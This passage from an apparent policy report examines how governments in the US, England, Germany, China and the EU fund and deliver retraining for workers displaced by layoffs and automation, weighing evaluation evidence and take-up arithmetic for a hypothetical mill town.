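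After a large layoff, a state or local board can apply for a National Dislocated Worker Grant, paid from a national reserve of $297 million that also funds other things. GAO's *Economic Adjustment Assistance* found that the Department of Labor missed the legal deadline for 9% to 20% of applications each year between 2015 and 2018. The numbers are small (three of 35 applications in one year and three of 15 in another), but grantees may serve fewer workers when a decision is late, because some people will have taken whatever job they could find.

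Trade Adjustment Assistance used to offer much more to workers who lost jobs because of imports or because production moved abroad. Congress let it lapse, and since July 2022 the Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers. The department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) reports that 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers were waiting by March 2025, and that benefits averaged $13,000 for training and $23,000 for income support. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would revive the programme but would not help most workers displaced by automation, because they would still have to show a link to trade. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate proposal, would add "transition wages" for people in retraining and require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits.

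### Short courses and small classes

Since July 2026, Pell grants, the main federal grants for students from poorer families, can also pay for short job training courses. The U.S. Department of Education's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2026) says these courses must last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks, with 150 to 599 hours of teaching. NAICU's *Accountability in Higher Education Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell (AHEAD 1.0)* explains that the governor must approve each course after consulting the state workforce board, and that the course must meet requirements for completion, job placement and earnings.

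A town gains a source of tuition money that doesn't pass through its own budget, and most workers can finish a 15-week course before their unemployment benefits run out. But small colleges may find it hard to meet the law's requirements that 70% of students complete the course and 70% of those who complete it find work. If each student has a 75% chance of finishing, a class of 12 needs at least nine to finish and will miss the completion target about 35% of the time by chance. A college with 120 such students would miss it about 9% of the time. Combining several years of results would reduce this problem but delay the approval of new courses.

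The grants will also take time to reach students. *Workforce Pell*, a guide from the American Institutes for Research, notes that states still had to set up approval processes and define eligible occupations, and predicts that early work will focus on policy rather than enrolment.

### Unsteady federal money

American boards also cannot be sure that their funding will continue. WIOA's original authorisation ended in 2020, and Congress has since funded the programmes through annual budgets. In late November 2026, federal funding was secure only until 11 December, according to ACTE's *DC Digest* (2026). The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more training money, calculates that funding for the Department of Labor's workforce programmes has fallen by nearly half in 25 years, after adjusting for inflation.

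Larger changes may follow. A House subcommittee proposed cutting the main WIOA formula grants by 62% while leaving the money for displaced workers largely intact (Ravnitzky-Silberglied, 2026, *FY27 House Labor-HHS-Education Subcommittee Proposes Steep Workforce Cuts*). The subcommittee's chair, Robert Aderholt, said such programmes "provide limited return on investment" (NAWB, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS-Education Bill*). Displaced workers could still be worse off, because the same job centres serve everyone and less money would have to cover their rent and managers.

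The president's budget instead proposes merging about a dozen programmes into one grant to each state. *FY27 Labor-HHS Appropriations*, a lobbying paper from the local workforce agency Michigan Works! Southwest, puts total funding for the grants at $3.425 billion, $1.2 billion less than the programmes get now. It also notes that Congress rejected the same merger for 2026.

Uncertainty does damage even when the cuts don't happen. The National Association of Workforce Boards surveyed 139 boards during the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, and its *A System Under Strain* (2025) reports that many reduced programmes, delayed services or adjusted staffing. Boards in trouble may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common these problems were. A board that dismisses its advisers in a shutdown can't quickly replace them if a mill closes the following month.

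### England: different rules on each side of a boundary

England's Adult Skills Fund pays colleges and other providers to teach people aged 19 and over. Well over half of it now goes through the Greater London Authority and combined authorities. In a combined authority, neighbouring councils share powers, usually under an elected mayor. All these authorities can move money between courses and colleges and change some of the rules, such as the earnings below which a course is free. Two workers with the same pay can therefore face different fees if they live on opposite sides of a boundary.

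Where no such authority exists, the national government usually funds colleges directly under national rules. Stoke-on-Trent, historically the centre of the British pottery industry, was in this position in 2025. If a pottery automated, the council could ask local colleges to offer other courses but could not move the adult skills budget to pay for them. Employer groups write local skills plans for every part of the country, and colleges have to take these into account, but the plans come with no funding.

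The national government provides other help everywhere. Employers planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must notify the government at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if there are 100 or more. The national network of job centres then offers advice and may pay for some training. An English town without devolved powers therefore still gets help, but it has less say over what people learn.

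The government wants to extend devolution to all of England and replace the smallest councils with larger ones, using around 500,000 people per council as a guide. That should give more places an authority with specialist staff. It would also put many towns inside an authority where most voters live outside the town.

### Germany: one agency for the whole country

Germany's Federal Employment Agency has about 150 local agencies with several hundred branch offices. Employers and workers pay for most of its work through unemployment insurance contributions, currently 2.6% of wages up to a ceiling. When a small town loses its factory, the local office can draw on a national budget and expertise, and the town doesn't have to win a grant.

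The agency often gets involved before anyone is out of work. Firms with more than 20 employees must notify it of large-scale dismissals, which normally can't take effect for a month. Management and the works council may then set up a transfer company, which employs the workers for up to a year while they look for jobs or train. The agency replaces 60% of their lost net pay, or 67% for parents. Unemployed people can receive a voucher for an approved course and keep drawing benefits while they attend.

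The agency also subsidises training for people who still have jobs but whose work is changing. The course must last more than 120 hours. For a firm with fewer than 50 employees, the agency can pay the full cost of the course and 75% of wages during it. For a firm with 500 or more, it normally pays 25% of each. In a one-company town, the main employer therefore gets a lower rate of subsidy than its small suppliers. The lower rate makes sense if large firms can afford to train their own staff, but a large firm in decline may prefer to dismiss people.

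A separate allowance covers firms where structural change affects a large part of the workforce. At least 20% of employees must need training, or 10% in firms with fewer than 250. The agency replaces part of the trainees' pay, and the employer pays for the course. The allowance suits a factory that automates gradually, because nobody has to lose a job first. Management and employees normally have to reach a formal agreement.

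Towns have little control over retraining. Advisers follow national rules, and a training voucher is of little use if no approved school nearby offers the course. Rural classes can also fail to attract enough students, in both Germany and Georgia.

### China: payment by the certificate

In China, county and city labour bureaus administer much of the retraining. They publish lists of subsidised courses, approve training schools and pay a fixed amount for each person who earns a certificate or, under some schemes, finds a job. The central government sets targets. In 2019 it set aside 100 billion renminbi from unemployment insurance funds and called for more than 50 million subsidised training places over three years, an average of at most 2,000 renminbi (under $300) per place. Under a later campaign, it aims for at least 30 million places from 2025 to 2027.

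This amount pays for a short course in welding or elder care, not for a new profession. The system can expand quickly because the bureaus don't need to design each programme, but someone has to check that the classes take place. Chinese auditors have found schools claiming subsidies for false or ineligible trainees. In a small county, a few officials with ambitious targets have little time for inspections and a good reason to measure success by the number of certificates issued. A county that relies on its own budget to top up the national rates also has less to offer after losing its main industry.

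Chinese law gives the bureaus some warning of layoffs. An employer that wants to dismiss 20 or more people, or 10% of its workforce, for economic reasons must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days in advance and report the plan to the labour authorities. As in the other countries, employers do not have to report posts they leave empty.

### European funds and their thresholds

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for training, advice and job searches after large layoffs. Since 2021 it has explicitly covered job losses from automation. A national government has to apply, normally after at least 200 people (500 before 2021) have lost their jobs within four months at one company and its suppliers. The government can also reach that threshold by adding up job losses in one industry across neighbouring regions over six months.

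If the example town lost all 3,000 jobs in a single month, its losses would be fifteen times the threshold, but if it lost them evenly over ten years, it would not qualify, because only 100 jobs would go in any four months. The rules allow exceptions for small labour markets, but a national ministry has to argue the case, and the application is due within 12 weeks of the layoffs meeting the criteria. In 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the fund to workers who are about to lose their jobs.

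The fund pays 60% to 85% of the cost, and national or local governments or the employer must pay the rest. A 2024 budget revision cut the fund's yearly limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At €5,000 per person, €30 million would support 6,000 people a year, enough for two towns like the example. Governments have often spent much less than the fund awarded them, because they had to estimate the number of trainees before the workers had decided what to do.

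The Just Transition Fund is far larger, at more than €19 billion for 2021 to 2027. It supports a list of areas, agreed between governments and the Commission, that depend on coal, peat, oil shale or carbon-intensive industries, and it has no layoff threshold. A lignite town can therefore get money for retraining before its mine closes, but a town whose insurance offices automate gets none. Spending began slowly because the Commission approved many of the area plans only in late 2022 or later. More than half of the money came from the EU's pandemic recovery package, whose payments end in 2026, so regions that started projects late had little time to catch up.

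### Why the neediest towns may not get the money

Competitive grants favour places that already have staff to write applications. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, estimated in 2020 that each bid cost a council around £30,000. If one bid in four succeeds, a council spends £120,000 for each grant it wins. A large city can spread this cost over many bids and reuse its data. A small town pays about the same for its first attempt and is more likely to fail. The British government recognised this problem and gave £125,000 to each of the English councils it considered most in need, to help them bid for its Levelling Up Fund.

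Matching rules create another barrier. The US Economic Development Administration, which funds local projects such as training centres, normally pays 50% to 80% of the cost. If the example town wanted a $5 million centre, it would have to find between $1 million and $2.5 million. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the roughly $10 million in spending it could still change after its revenue fell. Matching discourages towns from proposing projects they don't value, but it also excludes towns that lack the money. Many European funds let poorer places contribute less, which reduces the problem without removing it.

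Grant rules can also change while a town is preparing its bid. *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight* (Fischler, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a short-term spending agreement in Washington was to pause a proposed overhaul of how the government makes grant decisions.

Automatic funding doesn't guarantee results either. *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth and Investment Effects of Regional Transfers* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2013) examines the EU's largest regional grants. Regions qualified if their output per person was below 75% of the EU average, so the paper compares regions just below the line with similar ones just above it. It also estimates how the effect of the grants varied with workforce education and quality of government. Only about 30% of the regions that received the money turned it into faster growth in income per person, and these had better-educated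 workers and better institutions.

The grants paid mostly for things other than retraining, and the regions were much larger than a single town, so the 30% can't be applied to a mill town's training programme. Educated, well-run regions may also have had advantages that the study did not measure. But the result fits what happened in the United States after imports from China grew, when places with more graduates recovered better. The result suggests that part of a grant to a weak administration should pay for staff, even if fewer people get training in the first year.

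### How prepared city governments are for AI

Most surveys of cities and AI cover how city governments use the technology, not whether they could help workers who lose jobs to it. Rice reports that 96% of American mayors are interested in using AI, but only 10% have assigned staff to it and 9% of local governments have a formal policy. Thirty-eight percent of technology leaders say their organisations are not ready to use AI safely and effectively.

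These percentages come from different surveys of different groups. The 96% matches a 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies survey of about 100 cities, in which only 2% were using generative AI. That survey is three years old, and use has probably grown a great deal since. Larger cities are also more likely to answer such surveys, so small towns may be further behind than the figures indicate.

A town can arrange a nursing course without a chief AI officer. The figures matter more because they suggest how few specialists city halls employ. If nobody at city hall follows what the software can do, the town will struggle to judge which jobs at its hospital or university are likely to be lost. State governments may not be able to help. Lalla cites an estimate by the consulting firm BCG that fewer than 20% of states have workforce plans that address AI.

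### Local or central control

Federal job training began in 1962 with a programme for workers displaced by new technology, and Congress has since moved control between levels of government. At first, regional offices of the Department of Labor gave money directly to local providers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1973 Congress handed decisions to about 470 local governments and groups of governments. In 1982 it sent the money through governors to 640 local areas. Ten states now each count as a single local area and manage all their Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) money at state level, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours giving states more control.

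Supporters of merging local boards argue that it would reduce overheads and simplify coordination, and that some boards can't handle complicated finances. NAWB's *Workforce System Consolidation* (2026) replies that critics blame the boards for limits that Congress wrote into the law, such as the boards' lack of authority over partner programmes. NAWB represents the organisations that would disappear, but its point about the law is correct. Its argument about finances is less convincing, because a small office has difficulty with federal accounting regardless of who wrote the rules.

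Local control works best where personal contact matters. A board member who runs a factory may know which firm will hire in the spring, and workers may trust an adviser from their own town more than a stranger. But this closeness can do harm in a one-industry town, where the main employer may sit on the board and prefer courses that keep its own plant supplied with workers. An outside agency can more easily advise workers to leave the trade.

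Central control also brings in money from places the shock didn't reach, which no town can do for itself. But central formulas can be badly designed. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of Adult Activities Allotment Formula under WIOA* found that two of the three factors that decide states' shares of WIOA money for adults don't clearly match the people the programme serves. Little research compares local and central control directly, and national comparisons can't show which works better, because countries such as Germany and the United States differ in much more than their employment agencies.

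Retraining work can be divided according to the scale each task needs. Income support, labour-market data and accounting are cheaper or more reliable on a large scale, while finding workers and talking to employers require someone nearby. The right scale for teaching depends on the course. A basic computer class can fill in almost any town, but a course for machinery mechanics may need trainees from three counties.

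### Sharing staff across a region

Several towns can share staff that none could afford alone. If five towns share a labour-market analyst who costs $100,000 a year, each pays $20,000. They can also share a team of advisers that moves to whichever town has layoffs. Sharing advisers works best if the towns depend on different industries, because five carpet towns would all need them in the same year.

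Many American workforce boards already cover several counties, and English combined authorities follow a similar principle. Lalla recommends regional organisations that bring together employers, colleges, charities and governments, and cites Tulsa Innovation Labs, which Lalla founded in Oklahoma in 2019. Lalla credits it with "catalyzing up to 70,000 jobs", but that is a founder's estimate of jobs that may follow. Tulsa also has about 400,000 people, and wealthy foundations that most mill towns lack.

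A retraining body shared by several towns usually works best when it covers the local labour market, but a very isolated town may have to join with places beyond commuting distance. The partners can share an analyst, an accountant and a grant writer, but each town still needs its own adviser and a classroom. The members must also agree on how to divide the votes. If votes follow population, the largest city can decide which courses the region buys, and the nearest class for displaced machine operators in a town of 15,000 people may be an hour's drive away.

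## What retraining achieves and how many workers it reaches

Retraining has raised displaced workers' earnings in some programmes and made no measurable difference in others. Its effect on a town also depends on how many people start a course, finish it and get a job they would not otherwise have found. Most displaced workers may never start a course, even when it is free.

### Janesville after its car plant closed

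General Motors ended production at its assembly plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, a city of about 60,000 people, in December 2008. Thousands of people lost their jobs at the plant and its suppliers during a recession, and many of them enrolled at the local Blackhawk Technical College. Amy Goldstein, a journalist at The Washington Post, followed several families for the book *Janesville* (2017). With help from labour economists, Goldstein also linked the college's records to state wage records and compared laid-off workers who had retrained with others from the same area who had not.

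The retrained workers were less likely to have steady work, and those who had jobs had lost more of their former pay. Many had also left the college without finishing their course.

Part of the difference probably reflects who enrolled. A laid-off welder who gets a good offer in the first month has no reason to spend two years at college, so people with the best prospects tend to end up in the untrained group. Timing matters too, because someone who took a job in 2009 already had experience in it when former colleagues left college and began to apply. But retraining doesn't create jobs, and Janesville had just lost its main industry. Goldstein's comparison can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

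### Lenient and strict case examiners

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) addresses the problem that workers who enrol in retraining may differ from those who don't. It studies Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed federal programme for workers who lost jobs because of trade. Department of Labor examiners decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified. Some examiners approved far more petitions than others, and the department assigned cases mainly according to who had time for them, so similar groups could get different decisions by chance.

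Hyman measured how lenient an examiner was by the share of that examiner's other petitions that succeeded:

$$L_{jp} = \frac{A_j - a_p}{N_j - 1}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of petitions that examiner $j$ decided, $A_j$ is the number approved, and $a_p$ is 1 if the examiner approved petition $p$ and 0 if not. A petition was 6 percentage points more likely to be approved if its examiner was 10 points more lenient. Suppose workers with the more lenient examiner later earned $600 more a year on average. Since only 6 in 100 of them were approved because of the examiner's leniency, the effect of approval would be $600 / 0.06, or $10,000 a year. Hyman made these comparisons within industries and allowed for differences in examiners' experience.

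The data cover about 300,000 workers displaced from 4,700 plants in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Hyman could match only plants that did not share an address, and describes the sample as representative of rural, stand-alone factories. Hyman's study is therefore the large evaluation that comes closest to a mill town's situation, although the data exclude Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio.

In a simple comparison, approved workers earned $964 a year less after the training period than workers whose petitions were denied. When Hyman instead used differences in examiners' leniency to estimate the effect, approved workers earned $10,256 a year more. A comparison like the one in Janesville can therefore be wrong about whether training raises or lowers earnings.

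Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay. The $50,000 total is less than nine years at $10,256, probably because it counts years in which a worker is missing from the records as years without earnings.

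The yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. The 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports the same total and the same decline. But the gains did not fade in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suggests that short vocational courses taught skills that soon lost their value. Between 2001 and 2007, trainees most often trained as computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants or nursing aides. Language models can now do much of the work in the clerical jobs on this list, so a factory worker who retrained for one of them could face automation a second time.

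The gains were almost twice as large for workers from counties with above-median unemployment. In those counties, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Workers who moved seem to account for most of the gains, although movers and stayers may have differed in other ways. The programme could help workers in hard-hit towns partly by preparing them to move away. Few factory workers left after the trade shock without such help, so training may have given workers more choice about where to live as well as which jobs to take.

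The effect may be smaller than estimated. The estimate averages over all approved workers, including those who never used the programme, and Hyman cites an estimate that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers used it. Even at 45%, a gain of $50,000 per approved worker means about $111,000 per participant, or four years of their pre-layoff pay. Either take-up was much higher in cases where approval depended on the examiner, or the estimate is too high. An earlier evaluation by Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar people on unemployment benefits and found little effect within four years, but its participants finished training during the recession, when few employers were hiring.

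### A lottery for job-centre services

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a trial of the main federal services for displaced workers and other adults under the previous law. More than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centres took part between November 2011 and April 2013. A lottery placed each person in one of three groups. The first group could look for work in the centre's resource room, the second could also get help from staff, and the third could do both and apply for public money to pay for training.

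| Services on offer | Started any training within 30 months | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic services | 34% | |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% | $3,300 to $7,100 more than with basic services |
| Basic services, staff help and funded training | 50% | No clear gain over staff help |

The trial could have missed a real benefit from training, because the offer of funding raised enrolment by only 9 percentage points. Many people without access to the programme's training money paid for a course themselves or found another grant. If a course raised a trainee's earnings by $3,000 a year, the average difference between the two groups would be $270, which is hard to detect among people whose earnings vary by thousands. The small rise in enrolment also suggests that a training budget buys less additional training than the number of funded places implies. The courses were not always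 well chosen either. Only 41% of people in the third group who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

Staff help was cheap and effective. People who could get it received an average of only 27 more minutes of individual advice than those who couldn't, along with more workshops and skills assessments. The help raised their earnings by 7% over three years according to employers' reports to the government, or by 20% over 30 months according to surveys. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it covers everyone in the trial and doesn't depend on memory. Mathematica estimates a net benefit to society of $3,000 to $8,500 per person. If 1,000 of the example town's 3,000 displaced workers used such help and gained as much, together they would earn $3.3 million to $7.1 million more over about three years.

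However, the participants differed from typical factory workers. About a quarter had not had a job in the previous five years, and the trial excluded people in Trade Adjustment Assistance. Mathematica also left out 76 local areas where fewer than 100 people a year received staff help. Including those areas would hardly change the national average, since they served only 2% of all people who received such help, but without them the trial provides little evidence about how well the smallest offices work.

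### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from programmes that train people for specific, well-paid jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Staff choose an industry such as health care or information technology (IT), screen applicants, and teach both technical skills and workplace behaviour. They also help graduates find jobs, and some stay in touch with the graduates and their employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised trials of such programmes with 6,465 participants in total.

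| Trial | Location | Earnings effect in year 2 | Latest earnings effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | New York, Tulsa, north-east Ohio | +14% | +12% in year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Boston, Milwaukee, New York | +29% | Not measured later |
| Project Quest | San Antonio | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | +15% in year 11 |
| Year Up, for young adults | Cities across the United States | +39% | +34% in year 5 |

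These earnings gains have lasted, unlike those from Trade Adjustment Assistance. They came mostly from moving people into better-paid occupations rather than from raising employment. WorkAdvance, for example, raised the share of participants working in the chosen industry from 21% to 45%. It also raised the share of people with a job by about 5 percentage points in the second year, but this effect had faded by years five and six. Year Up's effect on employment had faded by year three.

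Costs were modest relative to the best results. Per Scholas, the New York IT programme in WorkAdvance, cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used and raised earnings by about $28,700 over five years.

Results varied widely between providers. In years two and three, Per Scholas, in New York, raised annual earnings by $4,877. The gains were $1,532 in north-east Ohio and $870 in Tulsa, neither clearly different from zero. A second New York provider, which trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up, had no effect. Differences in pay between industries seem to explain much of the variation. IT support workers earned around $49,000 a year, pest control workers $27,000, and personal care aides, a common job for the Ohio graduates, $13,000.

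Later trials were also less consistent. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28%. A community college programme in Arizona helped people gain health-care qualifications but had not raised their earnings after three years, and neither had three other health-care programmes. Those three gave people little more training than they would have found anyway, and Katz and colleagues think they aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did. Many small towns would choose health care because the local hospital is hiring, but a course for nursing aides may raise a former machine operator's pay far less than one for registered nurses.

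Screening also limits how widely these results apply. WorkAdvance applicants had to read and do mathematics at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, depending on the provider, and meet other conditions such as passing a drug test. The trials randomly assigned people only after screening, so it can't explain the gains. But the gains were measured among applicants motivated and prepared enough to pass, and a town that opened the same course to everyone might see smaller ones.

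### How retrainable are workers exposed to AI?

Most of this evidence concerns people who lost factory jobs or had low pay. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, looked at people whose previous occupations were exposed to AI. The most common of these were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, as Hyman's team told the Harvard Gazette (2025). They resemble the clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider both exposed and poorly placed to adapt. (One version of that index, covering 300 occupations, counts 3.3 million such workers, or 2.5% of the total, instead of the 6.1 million in the version described earlier.)

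Hyman and colleagues began with 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help, came from the same broad occupation, had similar exposure to AI and left their programme in the same year. After training, workers from AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, or roughly 14%. That gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations.

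Trainees from jobs exposed to AI gained more if they aimed for less exposed occupations. Those who aimed for highly exposed occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for the whole group. Still, workers from 25% to 40% of occupations could, on average, move into jobs that were both better paid and more exposed to AI. Former legal workers, such as paralegals, ranked highest.

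A revised version by Hyman and colleagues adds 2024 data, bringing the total to 1.9 million training periods. In this version, the gain for workers from exposed jobs rises from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from workers moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from new courses in skills that complement AI.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a town in the middle of mass layoffs. The largest gains came when employers were short of workers, and Hyman and colleagues think a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. The main estimates also include only people who had earnings in all three quarters after the programme, so they measure how much more trainees earned once employed, not whether training helped them find work. Three quarters is too short to show whether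 the gains last.

Caseworkers decided who received training, and they may have favoured people whose better prospects didn't show in the data. The lottery found no clear gain from training funded through essentially the same system. The two results could both be right, because the lottery took place when unemployment was high and had little power to detect a gain, but the difference between them is a reason to treat the $3,000 estimate with caution.

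Exposure to AI can also change faster than retraining courses can. The main exposure measure in the 2025 version dates from 2018 and mostly captures routine office work. An occupation that seemed safe to retrain for by that measure may not be safe now.

### Why good programmes are hard to copy in a small town

The most successful programmes operated mainly in large cities, where one occupation has enough vacancies for a whole class of graduates. If IT support provides 0.4% of jobs everywhere and a tenth of those jobs become vacant each year, the example town, with 40,000 jobs, would have 16 vacancies a year, and the large city, with 2,000,000, would have 800. Even if nobody else applied, a class of 20 would leave four graduates without a job in the town, while in the city it would fill 2.5% of the vacancies.

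Training for a single employer works only for as many people as that employer needs. If the town's hospital needs ten nursing assistants a year and one class fills those jobs, a second class will have none to fill. Even the first class depends on one firm's plans and has little power to bargain over pay. Katz and colleagues point out that too narrow a course can strengthen an employer's power over its staff, whereas certificates recognised across an industry improve people's chances of finding work elsewhere. However, residents of a small town may have to move to take those other jobs.

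A small number of trainees also means long waits. Suppose 600 of the town's displaced workers train over two years, divided equally among 20 courses, and each class needs 15 people. Each course would then start once a year, and someone who lost a job just after the start date would wait almost twelve months. If workers in the large city enrolled at the same rate, 3,600 people would train, and each course could start every two months. The town could run fewer courses more often, but then more people would have to take a course that didn't suit them.

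Screening further reduces the already small number of workers a town can retrain. If a programme accepts one applicant in three, it needs 45 applicants to fill a class of 15. A town can lower its admission standards to fill the class, but then it is no longer copying the programme that worked.

Trainees who live far from a free course still have to pay for travel. Someone who drives 40 miles each way, five days a week for 15 weeks, covers 6,000 miles and spends $900 on fuel at 15 cents a mile. The drive also takes one to two hours a day, and the trainee may have children to collect. Online classes would help with theory, but not with practice on machines or patients. When Katz and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody yet knew whether online versions of these programmes worked as well.

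Retraining may still work in a small town. Project Quest paid for support and guidance while its participants attended ordinary community colleges, so it did not need to fill its own classes. A town with a college nearby could do the same for a dozen people at a time. Results from the rural plants in Hyman's study also suggest that workers from small places can gain from training if many of them are willing to move.

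### When a trained worker takes someone else's job

A course can help the people who take it without raising the number of people in work. Suppose a warehouse in the example town advertises one job for a forklift driver and gets 30 applications. A laid-off mill worker with a new forklift licence gets the job. Without the course, another local applicant would have got it, so the course doesn't change the number of people employed in the town. Economists call this displacement, even though the applicant who loses out never held the job.

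Displacement can also make a trial overstate how much a programme raises employment. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people who get training and 100 who don't are all looking for work in the same town, and 50 in each group would find a job without the programme. If training lets five people in the first group take jobs that members of the second would have had, 55 trained people and 45 untrained people find work. The trial would measure a gain of 10 percentage points, even though the total number of people with jobs is still 100.

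Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested directly whether helping some job seekers reduces others' chances of finding work, in a French experiment reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They varied the share of young job seekers in each area who were offered help with job search, then chose at random who got the offer. This let them see how people without an offer fared when many others in their area had one. Those people became less likely to find work where unemployment was high, but there was little sign of this where it was low.

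A town that has just lost its main employer is much more like the first kind of area. In the earlier calculation, the layoffs raised job seekers per vacancy in the example town from 1.3 to 3.8. This also weakens the case for staff help, which had the clearest results in the American lottery. If advisers mainly help people apply sooner or write better applications, part of the gain may come from jobs that other residents would otherwise have got, an effect the lottery could not have detected.

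Displacement should be smaller when a course prepares people for jobs that employers can't fill. If a hospital has had empty nursing posts for a year, a newly trained nurse can fill one without taking the job from someone else. A former clerk who becomes a nurse also stops competing for shop and office jobs, which leaves more of them for others. Katz and colleagues argue that industry-based programmes limit displacement by choosing growing occupations of this kind, but acknowledge that their trials provide no direct evidence on displacement.

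A programme that causes some displacement can still be worthwhile. A council may prefer a job to go to someone who has been out of work for two years rather than to someone with several other options. But it shouldn't count that job as an additional job for the town.

### How many of the 3,000 workers would benefit

The number of additional people in work is the product of five figures:

$$J = W \times e \times t \times c \times g$$

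Here $W$ is the number of displaced workers, $e$ the share who are eligible, $t$ the share of eligible workers who use the programme (take-up), $c$ the share of participants who finish, and $g$ the rise in finishers' chance of having a job. The table applies the formula to the example town with illustrative rates and gives measured rates where they exist.

| Step | Illustrative rate | People remaining | Measured rate |
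|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | | 3,000 | |
| Eligible | 80% | 2,400 | Depends on the rules and the budget |
| Start a course | 25% | 600 | 25% to 45% |
| Finish it | 70% | 420 | 78% |
| In work because of it | 15 points | 63 | About 5 points |

The scheme would put 63 more people in work, or 2.1% of those who lost their jobs. Many more of the 420 graduates would have jobs, but most of them would have found work without it. Including losses at suppliers and shops, the town has lost between 4,050 and 6,300 jobs, so the scheme would offset 1.0% to 1.6% of the total.

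The measured take-up is the Trade Adjustment Assistance estimate that Hyman cites. In the Mathematica trial, 31% of the people with access to funded training used it within 15 months, even though all of them had already gone to a job centre for help. Some didn't want to train or couldn't afford to, and many local areas ran out of money. The completion rate comes from the same trial, in which 50% of that group started some kind of training and 39% finished. The employment effect comes from WorkAdvance.

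WorkAdvance's 5 points are an average over everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out, so multiplying by the completion rate would count the dropouts twice. Without that rate, the result is between 30 people (2,400 × 0.25 × 0.05) and 54 (2,400 × 0.45 × 0.05), and even this gain may fade within a few years.

Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance implies a much larger number. Approved workers had jobs for 0.64 more quarters a year, or 16% of the year, and this average already includes those who never enrolled. For 2,400 workers, that is equivalent to 384 more people in work. Some would be working elsewhere, and the advantage would be gone after ten years. The programme also offered up to three years of training and income support, far more than most towns could expect now. The size of the estimate is in doubt, so 384 is better treated as an upper limit, but the answer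 still depends heavily on which evaluation is right.

Because the rates are multiplied together, a 10% improvement in any of them raises the result by 10%, but some rates could change more than others.

| Change to the illustrative scheme | Additional people in work |
|---|---|
| No change | 63 |
| Every displaced worker is eligible | 79 |
| Everyone who starts a course finishes it | 90 |
| Take-up rises from 25% to 45% | 113 |
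| The employment effect is 5 points instead of 15 | 21 |

Take-up has the most room to improve, since a perfect eligibility rate would add only 16 people and a perfect completion rate only 27. But the employment effect is the most uncertain figure, and it determines whether higher take-up is worth paying for. Doubling take-up would add 21 people if the effect is 5 points, but if the effect is near zero, it would only keep more people in class and out of work for longer. A town should therefore check that a course's graduates are getting jobs before it tries to fill more places.

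Paying people while they train is one way to raise take-up. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining compensation with help to adjust. Such support is expensive. Even without wage replacement, Project Quest cost about $10,500 per participant. At that price, 600 places would cost $6.3 million, more than half of the roughly $10 million the example town could still redirect after its revenue fell.

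The main benefit of the industry-based programmes was higher pay, which job counts do not measure. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued that most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job rather than from time unemployed, and that public training budgets were too small to make up much of the difference. WorkAdvance raised average earnings by $1,965 a year in the second and third years. A gain of that size would recover about a fifth of the $9,000 a year that a mill worker would lose by moving from a $45,000 job to a $36,000 one.

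## Help that depends less on the local government

Retraining reaches few workers and needs colleges, advisers and employers nearby. National and state governments can instead help workers move, pay to bring new jobs to the town, or offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs. Wage insurance has the best evidence and needs almost no local staff, but it can't create vacancies. Policies that try to create them usually cost more and need more local work.

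### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the gap between a displaced worker's old and new wages for a limited time. If $w_0$ is the old wage, $w$ the new one and $\phi$ the share of the gap that the government covers, the worker's income is

$$\tilde{w} = w + \phi\,(w_0 - w) \quad \text{if } w < w_0$$

The American scheme, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered half of the gap between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years. It was for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. A mill worker who went from a $45,000 job to a $36,000 one would receive $4,500 a year without having to take a course. Total payments were limited to $10,000, which affected people whose pay fell by more than $10,000 a year.

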